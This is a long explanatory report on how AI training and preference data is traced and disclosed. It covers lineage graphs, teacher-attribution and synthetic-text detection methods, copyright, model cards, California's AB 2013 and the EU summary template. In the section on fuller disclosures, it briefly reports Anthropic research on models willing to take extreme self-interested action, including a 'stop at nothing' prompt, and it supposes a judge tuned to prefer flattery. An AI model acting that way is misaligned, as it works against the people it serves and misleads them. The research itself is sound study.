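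Test questions spread in the same way. Li and colleagues found material from five benchmarks in 19 datasets. Caco-1.3M, a mathematics dataset, contained 1,672 of the 4,406 problems in the Omni-MATH benchmark. It had not included the benchmark directly but drew on two datasets that had. The researchers used the graph to find where to look, then confirmed the leak by exact matching, because a link in the graph shows only that material could have passed along it.

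The graph's accuracy is unclear. Li and colleagues sent low-confidence links to human experts but give no error rate for the 971 links. If a document says only that a dataset is "based on" another, the agents guess the type of link or default to direct inclusion. At least one date is wrong. The graph dates FineWeb, a web-text dataset that Hugging Face released in 2024, to September 2021. Since the system uses dates to delete impossible links, a wrong date can remove a real link. The system also can't find sources that the creators left out of their documents. Checking a random sample of links by hand would have given a useful estimate of the errors, though not of the omissions.

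For preference data, the more serious gap is that the graph's nodes are all datasets. A link can record that a stronger model rewrote the answers, but the model itself is not a node, so some model-written datasets look like original sources. Li and colleagues selected 31 datasets without ancestors as "independent original knowledge sources", including GPT4-LLM-Cleaned, whose answers came from GPT-4. A graph like this would link UltraFeedback to TruthfulQA but not to the 17 models that wrote its answers or the judge that scored them.

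### A developer's own count

Developers don't always know where their own data came from, and few report what they don't know. The same problem arises with HiveTraceGuard-Pro, a small model that flags unsafe requests and replies in Russian and English, although its training data consists of labelled messages rather than preference pairs. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) reports that the developers generated 5,300 of the 464,092 training rows with language models. For these rows, it names three Qwen models and gives the sampling settings, the version of the serving software and, for two of the models, the level of compression.

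Another 38,000 or so rows are tagged "synthetic" and came from other people's datasets, and Oblakov and colleagues do not say what generated them. For every row with a generator they can name, there are about seven with an unknown generator. Their breakdown by source covers an earlier version of the data, with 424,040 rows, and they did not recompute it for the release.

The number of model-written rows is probably higher. The developers' table of sources lists a Russian version of Alpaca under human instructions, with the type "real". But a large language model produced Alpaca's examples, as Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) note in *Who Taught You That?*. The table also labels UltraChat, a collection of conversations written by ChatGPT, as "real". A dataset easily loses its synthetic label when it is translated or cleaned, so the record for each derived version should keep that label.

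### Identifying a teacher without a record

If the record is missing, the text may still contain clues. Some providers watermark their output, which can leave a trace in a student model trained on it, but researchers can also identify the teacher model without a watermark. Wadhwa and colleagues introduced this problem in 2025. They trained small GPT-2 models on the output of five open teachers and tried to match each student to its teacher. Comparing the wording of their texts didn't work reliably, but comparing grammar worked better. They replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "the landlord kept the deposit" became article, noun, verb, article, noun, and looked for sequences that each teacher favoured. This identified the correct teacher 51 to 71 per cent of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

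Rawat and colleagues get much better results by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. They take a candidate teacher's answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ and compute

$$\text{score} = \ell_R(x,y) - \ell_S(x,y)$$

where $\ell_S$ is the average negative log-probability per token that the student gives the answer, and $\ell_R$ is the same figure for the earlier version. A higher figure means that the model finds the text more surprising. If the earlier version scores 1.2 and the student 0.9, the difference of 0.3 suggests that training moved the student towards that teacher. The candidate with the best scores across many prompts is the likely teacher.

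This method identified the right teacher for all 19 students that the researchers trained and for seven public models, but the true teacher was always among the candidates. Deciding whether any candidate taught the student at all is harder. The method was right in 82.9 per cent of cases for students not used in calibration, but in only 60.5 per cent when the teacher was new, where guessing would be right in 50 per cent. When the researchers hid DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and used only its final answers, the method identified none of its students. Many commercial models hide their reasoning, and an outside auditor will often lack the earlier version as well.

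SCOUT, the method in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), needs only the current output of the student and the candidate teachers. It looks at patterns of grammar, discards those that all the candidates share, and checks whether the student is closer to one candidate than the candidates usually are to each other. It identified the right teacher for all 12 public models that other groups had trained further after distillation. This is good evidence that a trace of the teacher can survive later training, but weaker evidence that the method works for other teachers, because all 12 models had the same teacher, DeepSeek-R1.

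In controlled tests with three teachers, SCOUT identified the teacher of 18 of 19 students trained on mathematics and 15 of 19 trained on conversation. It produced no false matches when the researchers removed the true teacher from the candidates, but with only 19 students in each group, the true false-match rate could be as high as about 15 per cent. Accuracy fell sharply when the candidates included close relatives of the teacher. Jang and colleagues also found that further fine-tuning can erase the trace, so a negative result doesn't rule out a candidate as the teacher.

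Someone auditing a preference dataset usually has the answers but not the model that wrote them. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case with ATLAS, which adapts one language model to imitate each of five model families. It then picks the family whose imitation assigns the text the highest probability. On texts of roughly 90 to 220 words, ATLAS was right 99.7 per cent of the time in familiar conditions. Accuracy fell to 84.3 per cent for newer versions of the same families, and to 74.3 per cent when the subject matter was also new. At the lowest of these accuracies, an auditor could estimate which family wrote most of a large dataset but could not rely on the result for a single preference pair.

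ATLAS always selects from a fixed list of sources, so it can assign a text to the wrong source with high confidence when the true one isn't listed. When Ko and colleagues limited the list to GPT, Claude and Gemini, ATLAS identified the known teacher of all six distilled models they tested. It also matched 90.6 per cent of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's texts to GPT and 85.2 per cent of Kimi-K2.6's to Claude. Neither model has a publicly established teacher, and the researchers treat these results as resemblances.

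All four methods are designed to identify the model that wrote a text. A judge model only chooses between two texts, and none of these studies tested whether anyone can identify a judge from its choices. If a lab doesn't record which judge it used, these methods offer no way to find out.

### Finding synthetic text in a mixed dataset

Sometimes an auditor first has to find out whether people wrote the text at all. In the running example, the lab might want to check the public prompts. SynthSentry is a tool for such cases, and it needs no examples of synthetic text to learn from. As Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) explain in *SynthSentry*, it measures how varied the vocabulary is, how many rare word sequences occur, and how far three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. Synthetic text should score lower on all three. The measurements form a vector $f$, and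 the tool calculates its distance from those of text known to be human:

$$s = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average for the human text, and $\Sigma$ describes how much the measurements vary and how they move together.

Myakala and colleagues tested it on four generators. None of the three scoring models came from the same family as the generator being tested. The area under the curve, which is the chance that a synthetic document scores higher than a human one, ranged from 0.82 to 0.96. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 5 per cent of human text, the actual false-alarm rate was between 4.4 and 6.7 per cent, depending on the type of text. A simpler way of setting the threshold raised that rate to 21 per cent for legal, clinical and encyclopedic text.

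These figures are too weak to support an audit. Each generator test used only 12 human and 12 synthetic documents per run, and the largest generator had 135 million parameters, far fewer than the models that write preference data today. Most of the "human" text in the false-alarm test came from templates. The researchers also warn that short documents contain too little signal to classify one at a time, so the lab couldn't check a one-line question about a landlord by itself. It could score its 40,000 public prompts in 400 batches of 100, but it should expect about 20 false alarms even if people had written every prompt.

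Detectors that learn from labelled examples do much better. In a test by Ko and colleagues, ATLAS had an area under the curve above 0.99, even on new subjects and new model versions, while four detectors not trained on that benchmark scored from 0.51 to 0.80. But the new versions came from the five model families in ATLAS's training data.

### Rights in text without a human author

Lineage also affects what people may legally do with a dataset, and licence information is often wrong. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI and legal researchers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their sources in *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024). They found that on popular hosting sites more than 70 per cent of licences were missing and error rates exceeded 50 per cent. The problem persists in the training data of Oblakov and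 colleagues, who admitted sources by family, keeping those they classed as permissive, but have not yet checked each source's licence. One admitted family includes the Russian Alpaca, although Stanford had released the original Alpaca for non-commercial use only.

Tracing a licence to its source does not establish whether anyone owned the text. US copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that writing a prompt does not generally give a person enough control over the output to be its author. People can still own their creative edits, or a creative selection and arrangement of the material. EU law has no specific rule on AI output, but the Court of Justice has held that copyright protects only an author's "own intellectual creation", which lawyers generally take to require a person's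 free and creative choices.

The EU also gives database makers a separate right, lasting 15 years, if they are based in the EU and have invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. In *British Horseracing Board v William Hill* (2004), the European Court of Justice ruled that the cost of creating the data doesn't count towards that investment. Money spent generating preference pairs therefore probably doesn't count, though money spent checking the finished pairs might.

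| Part of a preference dataset | Likely position in the US and EU |
|---|---|
| Prompts and answers from a model | No copyright, unless a person edited them creatively |
| Verdicts from a judge model | No copyright |
| Prompts written by people | The writers own them, if they are original enough |
| Constitution and templates written by people | Copyright, usually owned by the lab |
| The selection as a whole | Copyright only if people made creative choices; a mechanical filter is unlikely to qualify. Possible database right in the EU |

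A copyright licence permits what copyright would otherwise forbid. If a dataset has no human author, its licence may therefore cover little more than the documentation, the human-written prompts and any database right. Creative Commons licences, for example, impose no conditions on material that is already free to use. A dataset's creator also cannot grant permission on behalf of other rights holders, so a permissive licence offers no protection if the generator reproduced a passage from somebody's book.

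Provider terms, by contrast, are contracts and don't depend on copyright. Jang and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic both prohibit customers from using output to train competing models. The customer who generated the data has agreed to this, but someone who later downloads the dataset may not have, and it is much less certain that the terms bind that person. The terms for open models vary. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, the judge for LLM-jp-4, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not restrict training on the model's output.

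Terms also change between versions. Meta's licence for Llama 3 prohibited using its output to improve other language models. Three months later, the licence for Llama 3.1 allowed this, provided that any distributed model trained on the output had a name that began with "Llama". A lab should therefore keep a copy of the terms that applied on the day it generated the data, and record which account or company accepted them.

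## What labs disclose in model cards and public statements

A provider's terms cover what customers may do with a model's output, but not what went into the model. For that, customers depend on what the provider chooses to publish, usually in a model card. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted developers to report how well a model works for different groups of people and under different conditions, so that nobody would use it where it performs badly. Only one of their nine suggested sections concerns training data. They expected that some developers would be unable to share details of that data, and asked those developers only for minimal information, such as how the data is distributed across the relevant groups.

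"Model Cards for Model Reporting" emphasised performance, which suited its two examples, a smile detector and a classifier for toxic comments. Anyone with test photographs can measure a smile detector's errors without knowing how its developers trained it. The cards for large language models, which developers often call system cards, are far longer but keep the same emphasis. One of Anthropic's has about 13 pages on an automated audit of the model's behaviour. Test results are also easier for a company to publish than training methods because they reveal less about how the company built the model.

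### What the cards contain about AI-generated data

The table below compares passages from Anthropic's system card *Claude Fable 5* (June 2026), OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, and Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025).

| Model | Passage about training | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | A "proprietary mix" of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data | Anthropic trained the model partly on synthetic data |
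| GPT-6 Astra | Alignment improvements ranging from the make-up of pre-training data to grading in reinforcement learning | OpenAI changed both the data and the grading |
| Gemini 3 Pro | "AI-generated synthetic data" in a list of sources; human preference data in post-training | Google used both kinds of data |

These passages don't show whether an AI model judged any preference pairs, because "synthetic data" could mean rewritten web pages for pre-training, worked mathematics problems or AI-judged answers about ethics.

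Some public explanations also give more prominence to human judges than to models. In its policy on personal data in training, Anthropic says that during post-training the model writes several responses and human reviewers evaluate them. Further down, the policy mentions Constitutional AI and lists "data we generate internally" as a source, without further detail. A reader would probably conclude that people do most of the evaluating, but Anthropic stated in January 2026 that Claude uses its constitution to rank possible responses. The two accounts are compatible, but neither gives the share of evaluations that came from a model.

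### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of the index, published in December 2025, scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The researchers contacted 23 companies and asked for reports on their flagship models. They compiled the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, and gave companies a chance to clarify their practices. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. The researchers had rewritten many of the indicators and added new companies, so the fall doesn't measure a change in behaviour alone, but they also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to disclose. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

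Two of the indicators concern synthetic data. One measures whether a developer discloses its five largest sources of that data by volume, and the other whether it discloses the main purpose of the data from each source. A source is the model or other non-human mechanism that generated the data. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from the research centre behind the index, gives Anthropic zero on both. Anthropic says the information is proprietary and withheld "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Anthropic did get a point for naming its general methods of acquiring data, including generating it internally. It scored on three of the 12 indicators about data acquisition.

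Anthropic scored zero on both synthetic-data indicators, and OpenAI must have as well. According to Wan and colleagues, OpenAI scored where Anthropic did not on only two indicators, which concern rewards for reporting flaws and the retention of user data.

A lab could earn full marks and still leave most of a generation record blank. Stanford CRFM provides an example answer for each indicator, and the one for sources is a single sentence naming a previous model and an early checkpoint of the current one. The lab in the running example could earn both points by stating that one unreleased checkpoint generated its synthetic data, mainly for preference training. It would not have to mention the constitution, the filter or the 18,000 discarded pairs.

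Ranking sources by volume creates another gap, because preference data is tiny compared with pre-training data. The 82,000 pairs in the running example would contain about 31 million tokens if they averaged 380 each. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026), prepared under EU rules, reports that the text used for Claude Opus 5 exceeds 10 trillion tokens. The pairs would be about three millionths of a corpus that size. A company could therefore fully list its five largest sources of synthetic data and still omit the model that judged its preference pairs.

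One of the index's indicators covers the instructions a company gave to the people who produced its data, but none covers the prompts it gave to models. A future edition could add the instructions given to the judge model.

### Constitutions and model specifications

Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec for its models. These are the most detailed public statements of how either company wants its models to behave. Outsiders can use them to object to a value before it appears in a product, and to tell whether a model misbehaved because it disobeyed its instructions or because the instructions were bad. But a constitution is at most one entry in a generation record, and the judge model may have received a different text.

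In December 2024, OpenAI researchers described deliberative alignment, a method in which models learn to reason about a written safety specification. The whole specification was too long to include each time, so the researchers prepared a version for each category of request, with detailed rules for that category and only an outline of the others. They gave these versions to the models that wrote and judged the training examples. Someone who had only the whole specification would not know which parts a particular verdict depended on.

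Anthropic's pipeline for advice on ethical dilemmas had even more intermediate text between the constitution and the data. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude the constitution and a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. Claude then wrote a list of relevant principles, types of prompt for each principle, and a scenario for each type. The principles determined which situations the data covered, so an auditor would need that list to find out what Claude had emphasised or left out.

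A published constitution also doesn't show how much weight each part had in training. In the running example, principle 7 governed far more of the training pairs than principle 11, yet the two look equally important on the page. Long constitutions make this harder to judge, because a paragraph can appear in every prompt and still affect almost none of the verdicts.

A constitution also doesn't show how well the training worked. Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on documents about the constitution answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. The gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, a production model. OpenAI acknowledges in the Model Spec that its production models do not fully reflect the document.

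### Fuller disclosures

Kutasov and colleagues disclosed much more than a normal system card does, including the wording of many of their prompts, the amount of data in each experiment and the effect of removing individual steps. They reported, for example, that 3 million tokens of advice on ethical dilemmas reduced misbehaviour as much as about 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests. They also named Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 as the only production models that Anthropic had trained on such scenarios. This helps readers interpret those two models' scores, since a good result on a test means less if the training data resembled it.

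Some published prompts include explanations of features that could mislead an auditor. In one experiment, a system prompt told the model to "stop at nothing" to achieve its goals. The researchers had found that this instruction encouraged misbehaviour, so they put it before well-behaved answers in the training data. Training on those answers reduced misbehaviour more with the instruction than without it. An auditor who found the instruction without this explanation could easily conclude that Anthropic wanted a ruthless model.

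Other prompts help explain the style of the data. To avoid repetition, the researchers told Claude never to use certain common names, including Chen, Johnson and Sarah. They also asked for documents in a range of tones, some of them critical of the constitution. A reader who hadn't seen the prompts might take the unusual names as a clue to which model wrote the documents, or the critical documents as a sign that something had gone wrong.

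Even this account leaves out parts of the generation record. In one description of the pipeline, the researchers identify the generator only as "the frontier model at the time", which is as hard to trace as a floating alias. They print one randomly chosen transcript from the advice dataset in full, which is too little for anyone to check the rest. They also say they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning, with "appropriately aligned rewards", but do not explain how they produced those rewards, which is the most important thing to document for preference data.

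They disclose that using the preference model from Claude's ordinary training to choose which answers to keep gave worse results than using a judge prompted to remove misbehaviour. They think the preference model was poorly calibrated for these situations. This is a useful warning for anyone relying on a general-purpose judge, but it would be more useful if they had published the data behind that model.

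Some developers release the preference data itself. Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, did so in 2024 with Tülu 3, a family of open models. Ai2 adapted the UltraFeedback method and named the exact version of the judge model, GPT-4o of 6 August 2024. Outsiders can read the pairs, count the topics, have another model judge the pairs, or train on them, none of which they could do with only a constitution.

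Ai2's later Olmo 3 models show why records of preference pairs have to keep the names of the models that generated them. For its reasoning model, Ai2 took the preferred answers from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of the size. No judge compared the two answers. Ai2 assumed the larger model's answer would be better and labeled it as preferred. Without the two names, an auditor might spend a long time looking for the principles of a judge that was never used.

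People rated the answers in NVIDIA's best-known open preference datasets. HelpSteer2, from 2024, contains about 10,000 pairs of answers with human ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. NVIDIA used these ratings to train the reward model for Nemotron-4 340B, then used that reward model to judge synthetic data. According to NVIDIA, more than 98 per cent of the data it used to align Nemotron was synthetic. An auditor can therefore inspect the human ratings used to train the reward model, but would need the synthetic pairs to see how the reward model judged them.

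Releasing preference pairs doesn't guarantee good records either. Djuhera and colleagues found that some open data, including preference data from Tülu 3 and HelpSteer, lacked detailed annotations, though its release at least allowed outsiders to discover this.

### California's AB 2013

Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI systems to post a summary of their training data before making a system available to Californians. It covers systems released since 2022 and substantial updates to them. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111* reproduces the 12 required topics, which include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and types of data points, and any cleaning or modification. The law exempts some security, aviation and defence systems, but has no exemptions for small companies or open models.

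The twelfth topic is synthetic data. A developer must disclose whether it "used or continuously uses synthetic data generation" to develop the system, and the lab in the running example could satisfy this item by answering "yes". A developer may also describe why it needed the data. The law does not specifically require it to name a generator or judge, or to disclose the share of synthetic data or the instructions used to generate it.

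The legal definition also fits preference data poorly. FindLaw's copy of the law defines synthetic data generation as using "seed data" to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. That describes few-shot prompting, with the example prompts as the seed. It less clearly covers a judge model's choice between two answers, particularly if people wrote the prompts.

Two other topics could cover the verdicts. A developer has to describe the types of labels in any labeled dataset and give the sources or owners of every dataset. But it could describe the labels as "preferred and rejected" without saying whether a person or a model assigned them, and a synthetic dataset may have no copyright owner. A conscientious developer would name the judge as a source, but one that wanted to disclose as little as possible could argue that the source was the company itself.

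OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in five short paragraphs. Its only sentence on synthetic data is "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." The list of data sources in OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 is almost identical but omits synthetic data. For more information, the summary refers readers to the system cards.

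Anthropic's filing is longer and more structured. According to *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, both companies list synthetic data as a general category without identifying specific datasets. Goodwin notes that there was no official guidance on how detailed a "high-level summary" must be.

Tyler Johnston, a critic of the filings, points out in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* that Anthropic's filing describes its datasets as containing "billions of tokens", which looks far too low beside the 10 trillion in its later EU summary. The filing also lists four types of data: text, images, human preference data, and safety and adversarial data. It has no separate category for AI-judged preference data, even though Anthropic pioneered it.

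The gaps in the filing's content matter more than Johnston's headline complaint, which is that a detector classified the whole filing as AI-generated. That complaint is weak because a model can draft an accurate document if someone supplies and checks the facts. Johnston considers Anthropic's filing perhaps the best from the large labs and finds xAI's similarly vague.

### The lawsuit and the case for secrecy

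xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued to block the law in December 2025. It described its datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. The company argues that the law compels it to speak, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend enforcement against xAI while the case continued. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), the judge found that the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" had not shown that it was likely to win.

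The Ninth Circuit appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported that the court had not published a decision by 28 November and that the law, AB 2013, remained in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so the constitutional questions will stay open whichever side wins. AB 2013 has no penalties of its own, and the state would probably have to enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

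Labs have a commercial reason for secrecy, because choosing data takes expensive experiments that a rival can skip if it learns the result. In its reply brief, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could show competitors what to collect. Disclosures about alignment data could help competitors in the same way. Anthropic still published the final rewriting step that Kutasov and colleagues found so effective, which any competitor can now copy, and said it hoped other labs would use similar techniques. Sharing safety methods may hurt a company's competitive position less than sharing methods that improve a product's performance, or the company may think the benefits outweigh the harm.

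California's lawyers reply that the law calls only for high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. This argument is convincing for synthetic data, because competitors already assume that every large lab uses it, and confirming this would do a lab almost no harm. The argument is weaker for the open-ended topics. At the hearing, one of the appeal judges asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

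Supporters of the law also argue that secrecy harms the public. Two AI policy organisations and a group of AI researchers told the appeals court that nobody can properly assess a model without basic information about its training data. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), they warned that undisclosed data can conceal personal information, illegal material and test questions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the argument in a separate brief that courts should give governments more leeway when they require disclosure of accurate facts about a commercial product.

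When Anthropic declined to name the sources of its licensed data for the transparency index, it added that naming them would not necessarily make its development more responsible. That is a reasonable objection to disclosing a list of suppliers, but it is harder to make about a judge's instructions, because they are part of how a company chooses a model's values and readers can compare them with the company's published constitution.

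IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose far more than the largest labs do, though IBM may have less to lose from revealing its methods than a company competing to have the most capable model. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to other businesses were much more transparent than the rest, perhaps because business customers ask for documentation.

Most of these objections are to publication, so a lab could still show an auditor its prompts, model versions and discarded pairs under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor might leak a secret, but competitors would not receive it automatically.

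## Completing and judging the EU summary of training content

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires any provider that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. General-purpose models are, roughly, those that can do many kinds of task, including all the large language models discussed so far. Providers have to use a template written by the European Commission, whose AI Office enforces the rules. The template is much more specific than California's law and has a section for synthetic data that expressly includes AI feedback.

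### Who must publish, and when

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Open models are not exempt. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027, and may leave gaps where the information no longer exists or would take disproportionate effort to recover, as long as they state and justify the gaps. *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, by the think tank Open Future, warned that providers might present new releases as updates to old models to keep the later deadline.

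The AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Office can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for a provider with a turnover below €500 million is therefore €15 million.

The summary clearly has to cover preference data, since the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) states that it should cover "all stages of the model training", including alignment and fine-tuning. This applies whether or not anyone owns rights in the data, so a provider can't leave out preference pairs just because they have no human author. Documents that a model only looks up while answering a question don't need to be included unless the model also learns from them.

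A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change is large enough. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below that, so many companies that train open models on synthetic preference data don't have to publish a summary. A company above the threshold names the original model in its summary and describes only the data it added.

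### Section 2.5, field by field

Section 2.5 of the template covers synthetic data that a provider created, or had someone create, to train a model "directly on the outputs of another AI model". The examples are distillation and alignment, including AI feedback in reinforcement learning. There are five fields:

1. Whether the provider used such data, yes or no.
2. The type of data: text, image, video, audio or other.
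3. The name of each general-purpose model on the market that generated the data, with a link to that model's own summary if one exists.
4. Information about any other models that generated the data, including the provider's unreleased models. This includes a general description of their training data, if the provider knows it and people need it to exercise their rights.
5. Additional comments, which are optional.

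A provider that uses self-rewarding training, in which a model learns from its own verdicts, should treat the checkpoint that produced those verdicts as "another" model and report it. That checkpoint comes from an earlier round, and the template has a field for unreleased models.

Readers could use the links between summaries to trace a model's ancestry, as in a lineage graph. Without the field for unreleased models, a provider could train a private model on pirated books, train its public model on text the private model wrote, and list only synthetic text in the public model's summary. The European Commission says it requires a description of the private model's training data partly to prevent this kind of circumvention.

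The template's fields refer to models that "generate" data, so a provider might list the models that wrote answers and forget the model that judged them. The judge belongs there too, because the section covers AI feedback, which consists of the judge's verdicts. But the template doesn't separate the two roles, so a reader who sees three model names can't tell which model wrote the answers and which decided what counted as a good one.

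The template also doesn't require providers to disclose the constitution, the judge's prompts, the filters or the number of preference pairs. Providers don't have to give the share of synthetic data, only the total size of all their text in one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more. A developer with a corpus of 12 trillion tokens could increase its preference data from 31 million tokens to 31 billion and still report the same range.

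Suppose a lab rewrites its constitution so that the judge prefers flattery to candour, has the same model judge the same answers again, and retrains its model on the new verdicts. None of the required entries in section 2.5 would change. A provider has to update its summary, at six-month intervals or sooner, only if further training has made its content out of date. Here the only outdated entry might be the date of the newest data, in section 1.3. The Commission also allows several models to share a summary if its contents would be the same for each, so two models with opposite values could have the same accurate summary.

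### Where different kinds of preference data belong

A provider that downloads a synthetic dataset that is free for anyone to use reports it in section 2.1, which covers public datasets. The provider has to name the dataset only if it is "large", meaning more than 3 per cent of all the public data of that type used in training. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 300 billion tokens. UltraFeedback has about 256,000 answers, so even at a generous 1,000 tokens each, it would be less than a thousandth of the threshold.

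The provider could cover UltraFeedback with a general description of its smaller datasets, without mentioning GPT-4. If it had used GPT-4 to make the same pairs itself, it would have had to name the model in section 2.5. This rule makes sense for copyright because anyone who knows which public dataset was used can inspect it.

Human feedback generally belongs in section 2.6, which covers data from paid annotators and human feedback in reinforcement learning. Feedback from users can appear in section 2.4, on user data, where Anthropic mentions its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Some training data has to be split between sections. For the original Constitutional AI experiments, the model's comparisons would go in section 2.5 and people's comparisons in section 2.6.

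Section 2.5 excludes the use of AI models to clean or enrich data. One of the Commission's examples is writing text descriptions of images. This makes the exclusion surprisingly broad, because a model can learn from those descriptions as it does from any other text.

The notice doesn't cover AI verdicts on human-written answers. Suppose a lab takes pairs of replies from an advice forum and has a judge model pick the better reply in each pair. People wrote all the text, so the lab could argue that the verdicts are just metadata that enriches an existing dataset.

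The better reading is that the verdict belongs in section 2.5, which names AI feedback without limiting who wrote the answers.

The verdict also determines what the model learns. In the earlier DPO example, reversing the verdict would raise the loss from 0.46 to about 1.0, and training would push the model toward the other answer. Two answers are preference data only if they come with a verdict, unlike an image, which remains an image without its description.

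The exclusion fits better when the lab uses the judge's verdicts only to select data. Suppose the judge scores 100,000 human-written answers for candour, and the lab trains a model to imitate the best 10,000. The model learns only from human text, and the scores never enter the loss. A provider could reasonably call this cleaning and leave it out of the summary, even though the lab has used the judge to shape the model's values just as deliberately.

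| Data | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| Pairs that the provider's own models wrote and judged | Section 2.5 |
| Synthetic pairs that a contractor made for the provider | Section 2.5 |
| Synthetic pairs from a free public dataset | Section 2.1, by name only if the dataset is large |
| Verdicts from paid annotators | Section 2.6 |
| AI verdicts on human-written answers, used as preference pairs | Probably section 2.5 |
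| AI scores that only filter human-written text | Probably nowhere |
| A constitution that only the judge reads | Nowhere |

### The template for the running example

The lab in the running example starts from an open base model and adds little training of its own, so it probably doesn't have to publish a summary. Suppose that its European customers want one anyway, and that it trains the released model from its checkpoint of 9 March. The middle column of the table below gives entries that would satisfy the template, and the right-hand column gives details the lab could volunteer.

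| Field | Sufficient entry | Worth adding |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 Model dependencies | Open base model, version 2.1, with a link to its summary | Nothing |
| 1.3 Size of text data | Less than 1 billion tokens | 82,000 preference pairs, about 31 million tokens, and 90,000 example answers |
| 2.1 Large public datasets | The prompt dataset, with a link and a note on how the lab selected 40,000 prompts | Version 1.1; an unknown model wrote about half of the dataset |
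| 2.5 Synthetic data | Yes; text | 82,000 of 100,000 pairs kept |
| 2.5 Models on the market | The hosted commercial model, with a link to its summary | Its dated version; it wrote the 90,000 example answers and judged nothing |
| 2.5 Other models | An unreleased model, which the lab built from the open base model and the example answers | Checkpoint of 9 March 2026; it wrote 60,000 prompts and every answer, and judged every pair |
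| 2.5 Additional comments | None | Constitution version 1.2 and judge template J-5, both in full |
| 2.6 Other sources | No | Two employees checked 300 pairs, but the model did not train on their verdicts |

The prompt dataset counts as large here because it is the only public dataset the lab added. A company that trained a model from scratch could have used the same 40,000 prompts without naming their source.

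Completing the template also reveals the commercial model in the lab's lineage, which gives the lab a reason to be vague. If the provider's terms prohibit training competing models on its output, naming the model could mean publishing evidence of a breach of contract.

### Three published summaries

| Entry | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of summary | 2 September 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 17 July 2026 |
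| Type of synthetic data | Text, image, video and audio | Text and image | Blank |
| Models on the market | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 | Speech-to-text, language and vision-language models | Blank |
| Other models | Specialised internal and third-party models | Unreleased Anthropic models | Blank |
| Other sources (2.6) | Data from OpenAI, its vendors and experienced professionals | Physical texts | None |

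OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) comes closest to what section 2.5 requires. But it lists the three model names after the word "including", so the list may be incomplete, and it doesn't link to their summaries. OpenAI could have linked to at least one, since its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated five weeks earlier.

OpenAI adds that its specialised models may generate examples for purposes such as reasoning, coding and safety. It doesn't mention verdicts, so readers can't tell whether people or models did the grading mentioned in its safety overview.

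Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, lists only kinds of models where the template requires their names. Section 1.3 mentions preference data in its description of text and images, but none of the sections on sources explains who or what produced it. Section 2.6, where paid annotators' work belongs, mentions only physical texts. Anthropic's policy on personal data describes human reviewers who evaluate responses, so either section 2.6 is incomplete or their work appears under another heading, such as private datasets from third parties.

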